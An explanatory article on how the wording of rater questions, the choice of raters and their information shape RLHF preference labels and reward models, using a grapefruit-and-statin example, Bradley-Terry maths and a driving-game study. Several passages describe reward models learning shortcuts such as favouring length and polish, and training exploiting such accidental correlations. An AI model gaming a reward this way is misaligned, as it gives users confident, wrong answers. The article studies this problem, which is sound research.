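# What raters are asked when preference data is collected for reward models: accuracy, expert preference or informed user preference

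## How a rater's choice becomes a reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to represent how good the answer is. Developers of AI systems such as chat assistants use this score to train the system towards higher-scoring answers, or to choose the best of several generated answers. To produce training data for the reward model, a rater, who may be a crowdworker, a specialist or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The two answers and a label recording the choice form a preference pair, and the reward model learns from a large collection of these pairs.

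The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it from game playing and robotics in 2017, through a 2018 proposal to capture human preferences in dedicated reward models, to a 2020 project on summarising text. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. People can choose between them, although no answer key can settle which is better. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also use automatic checks of correctness and labels from other AI models. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

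Many prompts, unlike a request for a goldfish poem, call for facts. For these prompts, the label can depend on the rater question, the wording that tells the rater what to judge. The same two answers can get opposite labels when raters are asked "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?"

### Two answers about grapefruit juice

Suppose a user who takes a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, asks an assistant whether grapefruit juice is safe. Answer A is two sentences long: "I'm not a pharmacist, but it depends on the statin. Some interact with grapefruit juice and others don't, so check yours before drinking it." Answer B fills a page. It opens with "Yes, grapefruit juice is completely safe with all statins", then adds bold headings and a bulleted list of the vitamins in grapefruit. Both answers are invented, but grapefruit juice does interact with some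 statins and not others.

Answer A is right. The FDA, the US drug regulator, names simvastatin and atorvastatin as statins that interact with grapefruit juice in its consumer advice, *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*, and adds that the juice does not affect every statin. Grapefruit juice can block CYP3A4, an enzyme in the small intestine that helps break down many drugs, so more of the drug enters the blood and stays there longer. The FDA warns that people who drink a lot of the juice while taking certain statins risk liver and muscle damage that can lead to kidney failure. In *Do I need to avoid grapefruit if I am on a statin?*, the physician LeWine adds lovastatin to the affected drugs and gives rosuvastatin, pravastatin and pitavastatin as alternatives that grapefruit does not affect.

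The effect on blood levels can be large. *Effects of regular consumption of grapefruit juice on the pharmacokinetics of simvastatin* reports a trial in which volunteers drank a 200 ml glass of juice a day and took a 40 mg dose of simvastatin on the third day. Their total exposure to the drug over 24 hours was 3.6 times as high as with water (range 1.8 to 6.0).

There is less agreement about how strict the advice should be. Harvard Health Publishing's *Grapefruit juice and statins* reports expert opinion that a small glass is probably okay, because the studies showing dangerous effects used amounts of the active compounds found in a quart or more of juice. The simvastatin figures above measure drug in the blood, not injury. Answer B is wrong by all of these accounts, but two competent pharmacists could still disagree about how strong a warning answer A should carry.

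### From a choice to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest pipeline in four steps. Raters compare outputs by some criterion. If several raters judged the same outputs, the designers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. A reward model then learns to score any output by that criterion, and the designers use its scores to train the assistant.

The third step needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every answer a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a model that can output any number, so in practice the strength is exp(r), where r is the reward score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

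P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself and does not represent "1.5 units of accuracy".

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that the rater really made:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

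Suppose that partway through training the reward model scores answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 1.5. The difference r(A) − r(B) is −1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the rater picked A, but only about 0.31 if the rater picked B, which already had the higher score.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. It pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with equal strength. That strength is one minus the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.73 if the rater chose A. In a simplified example where one training step moves each score by exactly that amount, A rises to 1.23 and B falls to 0.77, which raises the probability of A to 0.61 and lowers the loss to 0.49. If the rater had chosen B, one such step would have widened B's lead from 1 to about 1.54.

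As Lambert describes the standard design, a reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one score. The same parameters score every answer, so a training step that raises A above B also shifts the scores of similar answers, including answers to prompts that have nothing to do with drugs. Reward models rely on this because nobody could collect labels for every possible answer, but it also means that a habit in the labels can spread.

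### What the loss leaves out

The loss uses the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, but not the question raters were asked about them. If one rater picked B because it looked more thorough, and another picked B because she believed it was more accurate, the two labels have identical effects on the reward model.

Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where developers can build a pair automatically by taking a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. This produces a verified label, determined by an answer key rather than a rater's impression. Lambert points out that a reward model trained on such pairs with the usual loss is still a Bradley-Terry model, so training treats labels based on correctness and labels based on taste in the same way. With ordinary preference data, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so a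 pair can be labelled even if both answers are wrong.

Some information disappears even before the loss is calculated. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced this to a binary signal for reward-model training, which removed the distinction between "far better" and "barely better".

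According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an outside analyst of a preference dataset typically gets the prompts, the candidate answers and the label, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater identifiers. Workload, breaks and what the rater had read beforehand are usually missing. The question raters were asked may be in a separate instruction document, such as the one OpenAI released for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model. But as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released fully open human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

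*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a choice but is absent from the data. It includes the rater's identity and the objective behind the comparison, as when developers pool labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. If a share q of raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when the reward model's probability for A equals q, which means a score gap r(A) − r(B) of ln(q/(1 − q)). As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 lay raters choose A because they are judging by general preference, while 90 of 100 pharmacists choose it. The gap is −0.85, in favour of B, when the model is fitted to the lay raters alone, and +2.20 when it is fitted to the pharmacists alone. Pooling the two groups gives A 120 of 200 votes and a gap of +0.41, a mild preference for A that neither group holds.

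Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove a bias introduced by the question raters are asked. Independent errors in both directions average out, but a consistent bias in one direction remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same argument about bias from rater stress and fatigue, though that effect is still an untested hypothesis.

### Training and selecting against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers use its scores instead of asking raters. In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the assistant generates a batch of answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases that Lambert describes), and the developers train it to imitate the top-scoring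 ones. Best-of-N sampling leaves the assistant unchanged. The system generates N answers to a user's prompt and delivers the one with the highest score.

With the worked example's scores of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, best-of-two sampling would give the statin user answer B. Reinforcement learning would make answers like B more common. Gehrmann warns more generally that training can exploit accidental correlations in the reward model instead of producing the behaviour its designers intended. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a reward model, but Coyne judges that nearly all of his analysis of raters' role still applies.

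### Surface features and the designer's three choices

Answers A and B differ in their claims and in their surface features, which are properties that can change without changing what an answer claims, such as length, formatting, jargon or confident tone. If B were cut down to "Yes, it's safe with all statins", it would still make the same false claim about the drug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and fluency among the common sources of error in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful and raters can choose a fluent answer that is wrong.

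Separating surface features from content takes some care. Answer A hedges twice, and only one of the hedges is a surface feature. "I'm not a pharmacist, but" is a matter of tone, and removing it wouldn't change what A says about statins. "It depends on the statin" is the correct answer, and replacing it with a flat yes would make A false. A rater who dislikes hedging in general may mark A down for both. Length is also hard to classify, because adding a list of the affected statins would make A both longer and more informative.

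The designer of the data collection chooses the question, who answers it, and what information that person has. These three choices partly determine whether surface features or facts decide the label. Coyne's list of design decisions covers who the raters are, how to word their instructions, and how to check and combine their labels. It has no separate entry for what raters know or may look up, which is easy to treat as part of choosing the raters. The Community Alignment dataset is an example in which all three were set. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people in five countries gave the labels. The instructions asked for their individual opinions, not conformity to an outside rubric, and told them to avoid the influence of news articles or other sources of information. This is a sensible way to learn people's own tastes, but read strictly, the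 instructions would also stop a rater from looking up the statin.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people interpret the same question differently and often construct a preference on the spot. A lay rater asked which medical answer is better might therefore judge the layout or try to judge the medical content.

The table shows a plausible label for the statin pair under each combination. These labels are guesses based on the content of the two answers.

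| Question | Person | Information | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | Lay rater | The two answers only | B |
| Which is more accurate? | Lay rater | The two answers only | A or B |
| Which is more accurate? | Lay rater | The answers and the FDA's advice | A |
| Which do you prefer? | Pharmacist | Professional knowledge | A |
| Which do you prefer? | User on simvastatin | The facts about simvastatin | A |
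| Which do you prefer? | User on rosuvastatin | The facts about rosuvastatin | A or B |

A lay rater asked about accuracy may still choose the less accurate answer, because they may have no way to check. *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* cites a survey of statin users in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province in which 62% were unaware of any interaction with grapefruit. The gap between an answer's real accuracy and a rater's impression of it is checking noise. Raters who can't check may base that impression on an answer's confidence and polish.

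The pharmacist's choice of A is an expert label that records a preference, not a judgment of accuracy. Given two correct answers, the pharmacist might choose the one with the clearer warning, or the one less likely to discourage a patient from taking a useful drug.

The informed user label comes from a user who has first learned the facts or seen the outcome, and it can vary from user to user. Someone on simvastatin has an obvious reason to prefer A. Someone on rosuvastatin learns that B's advice was harmless in her case. She may like having had a straight answer, or she may resent a page of confident text that was right only by luck. Seeing the outcome can even mislead a user. LeWine thinks an occasional glass is likely okay on a low dose of atorvastatin, so a user who followed B, drank one and felt fine could later choose B, even though its claim about all statins is false.

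Replacing the lay rater with the pharmacist changes both who is judging and what they know. If the label changes from B to A, the cause might be the pharmacist's years of professional judgment, or one fact that the lay rater could have read on the FDA's page in a minute. Distinguishing these causes requires a lay rater to read the page and then answer the same question as the pharmacist.

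## How surface features enter a label

Answer B in the statin example is long, tidy and confident, which could help it win in three ways. One is inference, where a rater who can't check the pharmacology treats the polish as evidence that the writer knew the subject. Another is taste, where a rater enjoys reading a well-organised page, whatever they believe about the drug. The third is that a reward model can learn to favour polish even when raters don't, because it can't check every claim either and polished answers may happen to win more often in its training data. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on training more robust reward models, uses the term shortcut learning for reliance on correlations that predict the training labels but don't match the intended task.

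Economists make the same distinction between inference and taste when they study hiring. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a 1957 model by Gary Becker in which employers dislike hiring members of some group. In a 1972 model by Edmund Phelps, employers have no such dislike, but they see only a noisy signal of each worker's productivity, so they use group membership as extra evidence. A rater who can't check the facts is in much the same position as Phelps's employer, and the same algebra applies with the surface feature in place of the group.

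### How much weight an uncertain rater gives to polish

The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. Let a be answer B's accuracy minus answer A's, and let s be the same difference for a surface feature such as length. Both differences are standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across many pairs, and their correlation is r. If s measures length, a positive r means that the longer answer tends to be more accurate, which is plausible because people who know more about statins often have more to say about them.

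The rater sees s but not the accuracy gap a. Reading the two answers gives the rater an impression of that gap, x = a + noise, where the noise has variance t (the checking noise). At t = 0 the rater knows the true gap, while at t = 4 the noise has four times the variance of the accuracy gaps.

Suppose that a, s and the noise follow normal distributions, that the noise is independent of a and s, and that the rater knows r. From the surface feature alone, the best guess for a is r·s, and the remaining uncertainty has variance 1 − r². The rater then averages this guess with the impression x, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable:

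best estimate of a = k·x + r(1 − k)·s, where k = (1 − r²)/(1 − r² + t)

This is Phelps's formula with r·s in place of the group's average productivity. Dividing the weight on s by the weight on x gives

relative weight = r(1 − k)/k = r·t/(1 − r²)

If the relative weight of polish is 2, one standard deviation of extra polish offsets an impression that the answer is two standard deviations less accurate. The weight is zero when the rater can check accuracy perfectly, and it grows in proportion to the noise in the rater's checks.

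So far the rater has been trying to pick the more accurate answer. If the rater is asked for a preference instead, suppose they add 0.3·s for taste to their estimate of accuracy and pick the answer that scores higher. This adds 0.3/k to the relative weight.

The table uses r = 0.4, with t = 4 for a layperson, 0.25 for an expert and 0 for a fully informed user. The last column applies the model to a version of the statin pair in which B is one standard deviation less accurate than A and 1.5 standard deviations more polished.

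| Rater | Question | Weight on s relative to x | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Accuracy | 1.9 | 82% |
| Layperson | Preference | 3.6 | 99% |
| Expert | Accuracy | 0.12 | 5% |
| Expert | Preference | 0.51 | 32% |
| Fully informed user | Preference | 0.30 | 0% |

The layperson asked about accuracy has k = 0.17, so the estimate is 0.17x + 0.33s. It is reasonable for this rater to use the surface feature, because across all pairs it raises the chance of picking the more accurate answer from 65% to 69%. But it lowers that chance on pairs like the statin one, where the more polished answer is less accurate.

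Asking the same layperson for a preference raises the weight on the surface feature from 0.33 to 0.63. The weight on the layperson's own reading of the content is still only 0.17.

An expert asked about accuracy has k = 0.77 and gives the surface feature a weight of only 0.09. The feature adds little information for someone who can already check accuracy, and using it improves the expert's choices by less than half a percentage point. Most of the expert's weight of 0.51 on the preference question therefore comes from taste. The expert's taste is as strong as the layperson's, but it adds only 0.39 to the relative weight, compared with 1.7 for the layperson, because the expert's reading of the content counts for more.

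The fully informed user has nothing left to infer, so the whole 0.30 weight is taste. This liking for clear layout is part of the answer if the label is meant to measure what the user wants once they know the facts, but an error if it is meant to measure accuracy. This user has a lower weight than the expert only because the example sets the user's checking noise to exactly zero. Someone who has just read one page of advice would still have some checking noise.

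### Errors that lean one way

The usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model makes a different assumption about rater error. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the formula follows if each rater compares the answers' true values plus a personal bias for each answer, and the difference between the two biases is drawn independently from the same logistic distribution for every pair. They also describe a rater's ability with a single number, ranging from random choices to perfect ones. A less able rater in this model makes more mistakes, but the mistakes don't favour long answers over short ones.

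Sun and colleagues calculate that, for one setting of rater ability and answer quality, raters label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. The layperson in the worked example gets 69%, so the two look about equally good if judged by their share of correct labels. But the layperson's mistakes tend to favour polished answers, so they don't average out. Taste is even harder to detect from the share of correct labels. Adding it to the layperson's choices lowers that share only from 69% to 68%, although the relative weight on polish almost doubles.

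### What the reward model adds

Even if raters used neither inference nor taste and every label were true, training could still put weight on an irrelevant feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar case for Direct Preference Optimization in *Selective Tie Learning*, using a simplified model in which preferences depend only on relevant features. In that model, the problem can arise if chosen answers have more of the irrelevant feature on average, or if differences in it correlate with differences in the relevant features. Both conditions depend on the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the problem, as Moya and colleagues note from their earlier work.

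The formula above also gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the reward model has its own checking noise of, say, 1 and is trained on perfectly accurate labels, its relative weight on the surface feature is 0.4 × 1/0.84, or about 0.48. If the labels come instead from laypeople asked about accuracy, whose choices already have a relative weight of 1.9, the reward model's weight rises to about 4.6. It can measure length exactly but accuracy only roughly, so it discounts the content a second time. A reward model built on a strong language model may well check facts better than a layperson, but even with no checking noise it would end up at 1.9, because training rewards it for predicting the raters' choices rather than for being right.

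In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested learning from correct labels, though with simulated robots and small neural networks. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a patient with a spoon. The researchers computed the preference labels from the true reward, so human inference and taste could not affect them. When the reward model could see everything that mattered, the trained robot succeeded 97% of the time. When they hid information about the food from the reward model, success fell to 4%. The model had put more weight on the distance from spoon to mouth, and had also picked up joint angles and arm movements that had no bearing on the true reward. A robot trained directly on the true reward, with the same information hidden, succeeded 99% of the time, so the task was still feasible and the fault was in the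 reward model.

### Changing the question, the person or the information

If raters can put their tastes aside when asked, the accuracy question should remove the effect of taste on the label but not the effect of inference. For the layperson, this cuts the surface feature's relative weight by about half, from 3.6 to 1.9.

Expertise and information reduce raters' checking noise, so raters rely less on a surface feature to infer quality. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) draws the same conclusion about employers, whose statistical discrimination may weaken or vanish when they have better information about a candidate. Expertise and information don't change raters' taste for the feature itself. They also don't remove shortcut learning, because a reward model with its own checking noise relies on the surface feature even when the labels are perfect.

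With these numbers, the choice of rater matters more than the choice of question. An expert asked for a preference relies less on polish (0.51) than a layperson asked about accuracy (1.9). This order reverses if the prompts are easy enough to bring the layperson's checking noise below about 1.1, or if experts' taste for polish is above about 1.4 instead of 0.3. So an experiment on simple factual questions and one on specialist medical questions could correctly lead to opposite conclusions about whether changing the rater or the question is more worthwhile.

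Raters in this model differ only in checking noise and taste. A layperson whose reading brought t down to 0.25 would therefore give the same labels as an expert with the same taste. Real experts may also care about different things, like the pharmacist who wants a clearer warning, but the model has no term for that.

### When raters misjudge the cue

The calculation assumes that raters know how closely polish tracks accuracy, but there is some evidence that they overestimate the link. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers to quiz and exam questions were correct. In one experiment, with 179 participants, the same answer could come with a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers balanced these versions across questions, so length provided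 almost no information about correctness and ideally would have been given almost no weight.

Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. More confident wording also raised their trust. But the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that a participant gave a correct answer more credence than an incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants may have been relying on a habit that works well enough elsewhere. Longer explanations also contain more reasoning, so length wasn't purely a surface feature here, and participants judged single answers rather than pairs. Even so, they seem to have inferred accuracy from a cue that was uninformative in this task.

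Overrating a cue can be hard to distinguish from liking it. A layperson who has no taste for length but believes that r is 0.6 when it is really 0.4 has a relative weight of 0.6 × 4/0.64, or 3.75. That is almost the same as the 3.6 for a layperson with correct beliefs and a taste of 0.3. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) warn that in hiring research, discrimination based on false beliefs can be mistaken for discrimination based on taste. They found that fewer than 7% of the empirical papers they reviewed had considered inaccurate beliefs.

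Ordinary rating data has the same ambiguity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the other measured features, the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. People also rated their chosen answer as more factual and informative when it was longer than the alternatives. They may have inferred these qualities from its length, but longer answers may also have contained more facts, or people who liked an answer may have given it high marks for everything.

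The participants' written feedback gives a clearer sign of taste. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The result is correlational, and the coding rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, but it suggests that taste can favor either longer or shorter answers. In the worked example, a layperson who dislikes length by 0.3 gives it a relative weight of only 0.18 on the preference question, because inference and taste nearly cancel. If the same person were asked about accuracy instead, the weight would rise to 1.9.

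Some of the formula's other assumptions are also too simple. If smooth prose makes a claim feel true, polish affects the impression x itself, and the formula understates polish's total effect. A single value of r can't describe every prompt either. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was longer or the topic controversial. More than one surface feature is usually involved, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated ones, each carrying some information about quality.

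Once raters know the facts, it should be clear whether a preference for length came from a false belief or a taste. The relative weight on length would drop from 3.75 to zero for a layperson who merely overrated it. For one who likes long answers, it would drop from 3.6 to 0.30 and stay there.

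## What a question asks for, and whether its wording alone changes the answers

In the worked example above, a layperson gave polish about half as much weight when asked which answer was more accurate as when asked which they preferred. That result assumes that raters answer the question they are asked and can set their tastes aside when it requires that. The closest controlled test of this assumption used a driving game and nine or ten people per question, so it leaves plenty of room for doubt. Designers first need to know why they should take a rater's answer seriously, because the reason determines what counts as a wrong label.

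### Why a rater's answer should count

Coyne describes three roles a rater can play. One is extension, where the rater stands in for the designers, who would label everything themselves if they had the time. The right label is then whatever the designers would have chosen, and they can overrule a rater they disagree with.

A rater's label can also serve as evidence. The rater may know something the designers don't, so her label can give them a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether simvastatin interacts with grapefruit juice, or about what some group of people believes or likes.

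The remaining role is authority, in which raters have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions count even if the designers think they are mistaken. He finds it implausible that a lone rater could have this right. A random or representative group of the public can have it, but probably only if the designers have agreed, at least implicitly, to accept the group's decisions.

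The question "Which answer is more accurate?" fits the evidence role most easily. Whether a drug interaction exists doesn't depend on what the designers or the public think. Coyne gives a judgment about medication dosage as an example.

An expert's preference is harder to classify. If the pharmacist prefers answer A because she knows the pharmacology, her label is evidence about a fact. If she prefers it because patients need a clear warning, she may be reporting her profession's standards, or just what she would say at the counter. Designers can also decide that they want whatever pharmacists want. Coyne allows for designers who want to track an outside standard in this way. They should then pick raters who track that standard well, even if those raters think nothing like the designers.

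An informed user seems to be the only person entitled to say which answer suits her, but that authority covers only her own case. A reward model will score answers for many other people, so her label is better treated as evidence, from a sample of one, about what informed users want.

The plainest question, "Which do you prefer?", is also the vaguest. Coyne points out that it need not be a request for evidence about anything. Designers could treat the replies as votes or as data about taste, and a rater who wants to keep her job might take the question as a test of whether she knows what the company likes.

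The role matters for recruiting raters, interpreting their disagreements and using gold labels, which designers treat as correct and test raters against. The table mostly follows Coyne, but the entry on gold labels for facts is an inference from his argument.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests | Designers' gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers | Appropriate |
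| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Someone is mistaken | Useful if the designers know the answer |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of other people's tastes | People want different things | Misleading |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | A split vote | Misleading |

Suppose 90 of 100 pharmacists choose answer A, as in the invented example earlier. If their labels are evidence about a fact, the ten dissenters are probably wrong, and recording only A loses little information. If the labels are evidence about what pharmacists prefer, there is no reason to expect high agreement, and the designers should keep the 90–10 split because it is the finding.

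The usual argument for taking a majority vote on facts is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. But if each rater is more likely to be wrong, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong too. In the previous section's model, a layperson asked about accuracy had an 18% chance of picking the right statin answer, and a majority of five such laypeople would pick it about 4% of the time. This is a good reason to follow Coyne's advice and choose raters by expertise for difficult factual questions.

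### What early developers asked for

InstructGPT's developers openly used their own preferences as the standard, which is extension in Coyne's terms. Coyne quotes them as "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

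The instructions were less clear about whose standards raters should apply. They told raters to "evaluate these outputs to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless by OpenAI's standards, her own or her community's, and the sentence doesn't specify which. Coyne argues that instructions like this produce mixed labels, because some raters guess at the designers' wishes and others report their own views. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree with each other.

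At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in 2022. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and didn't screen them for agreement. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the system, and hoped that a larger and more diverse dataset would make up for less checking. Coyne classes this as evidence, though he adds that the researchers kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed their own judgments with the raters'.

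Raters in a 2022 DeepMind project judged whether answers broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. This is closer to the accuracy question, because raters can check an answer against the rule. At the other extreme, OpenAI's researchers defined the goal of their 2020 summarisation project as producing summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgment.

These descriptions show what the developers wanted, but not how the same raters would have answered a different question. Coyne leaves that to future experiments.

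### A driving game with different questions

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (last updated in April 2026), reports several such experiments. Raters compared paths on a map, not written answers. Each participant first learned to drive a delivery van around a small grid. An ordinary move loses one point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. After learning these values, participants saw pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and chose one from each pair.

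The researchers wanted to get people to judge the paths by a standard of the researchers' choosing. One standard was the score so far, meaning the points collected on the path itself. (The paper calls this partial return.) Another was regret, the points a driver gives up by taking this path instead of the best one. If V is the most points a driver could still collect from a given square, then

regret = V(start) − (score so far + V(end))

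The two standards disagree in this invented case. Two paths start from the same square. One collects two coins in three moves, for a score of −1, and ends five moves from the destination. The other collects nothing, for a score of −3, but ends one move away. The path with the coins has the better score so far. But if there are no more coins on the way, its final total can be at most −1 − 5 + 50 = 44, while the other path's can reach −3 − 1 + 50 = 46, so the path with the coins has two points more regret.

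In the privileged-information experiment, every participant answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Some saw each path's score on the screen, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the participants who saw these numbers to use them. The experiment was a proof of concept, since developers who could calculate the true reward would not need raters.

In the training experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. They also changed the question, so the effects can't be attributed to training alone. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups answered "which path has the highest score so far?" or a matching question about the "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths by regret. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people on the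 van game and tested them on a spaceship game with different point values.

The question-only experiment is the one that isolates wording. All participants had the control group's training from the previous experiment, and only the question differed:

- "Which path do you prefer?" for the control group
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by score so far
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret

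A variant added tunnels that send the van to a random exit. A sensible decision can then turn out badly, so raters who judge the decision may answer differently from raters who judge the result. The researchers kept the question about decision-making and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they hoped would make people weigh both the points collected and where the van ended up. They call this third standard the change in expected return.

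The table gives the share of labels that match each target standard, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence. The significance column shows whether the target standard predicted the influenced group's labels better than the control group's. For the last column, the researchers trained reward functions on batches of labels and checked how often a van following the learned reward drove almost as well as possible. They judged these comparisons by eye from the plotted curves.

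| What changed | Target standard | People (influenced / control) | Labels matching the target | Significant? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training and question | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training and question | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
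| Same, tested on a new game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Same, tested on a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question only | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question only, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
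| Question only, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

Wording alone did change the labels in one case. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with the score so far by about ten points, which was significant at the 5% level. Asking about decision-making did nothing measurable. (The paper's summary table marks agreement with regret as rising in that experiment, but its detailed figures show the small fall given above.)

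The control groups suggest why. Most people who were asked only which path they preferred were already judging by something like regret. Their choices agreed with regret about 70% of the time, and with the score 55% of the time. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was close to a description of what they were already doing, so it could change little. The same could happen with written answers. If a lay rater takes "Which do you prefer?" to mean "Which is right, as far as you can tell?", switching to the accuracy question will barely affect her labels.

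In the tunnel variant, the question about which path to start with had no significant effect on agreement with its intended target, but it unintentionally made regret a significantly better predictor of people's choices. The researchers had picked their original questions carefully, by drafting candidates and holding a ranked-choice vote among themselves, but it seems they still couldn't reliably predict how people would respond to a new wording. This is a reason to test a rater question on real raters before collecting a large dataset with it.

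When raters were asked to judge by the score so far, their labels matched the target much better, but the reward learned from those labels was worse. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of learning from scores. If two paths have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change which path scores higher, but it can change whether the best plan is to finish quickly or to drive around forever. Raters can therefore do exactly what the question asks and still produce labels that lack information needed to learn the right reward.

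### How far the result carries over to written answers

The question-only experiment is small. The researchers recruited 60 people and discarded data from 33, mostly for weak understanding of the game, which left nine per question. Each person labelled 50 pairs, so the significance tests compare several hundred labels per group. But labels from one person tend to resemble each other, and no two people in a group saw the same pairs, apart from a final test pair. A few unusual participants could therefore account for part of a ten-point difference, and the reported significance level probably overstates the certainty.

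The game also left out most of what makes rating an AI's answers difficult. Participants could misjudge which route was best, but they knew what everything on the map was worth, whereas a layperson rating an AI's answer may never have heard of CYP3A4. A path also has no tone or formatting. The experiment gives no direct evidence about whether the word "accurate" would make raters less impressed by a long answer.

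The distinction between score and regret mostly disappears for written answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that language-model training usually treats an answer as a single step, in which case the standards they tested are effectively the same. They expect their methods to matter more for long conversations and other extended tasks.

The experiment supports the claim that people with the same training and information can give noticeably different labels when only the question changes. Showing people the relevant numbers had a larger effect, 27 points for the score and 20 for regret, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different recruitment sites and different sets of pairs. The larger effect fits the model in the previous section, in which a better question can remove the influence of raters' taste but can't supply missing knowledge.

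### Guessing what someone else would choose

A rater can also answer on someone else's behalf. Extension requires this, since the rater has to guess what the designers would say, and so does an instruction to choose the answer that a typical user would want. Raters can also do it without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed their choices would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they approved of.

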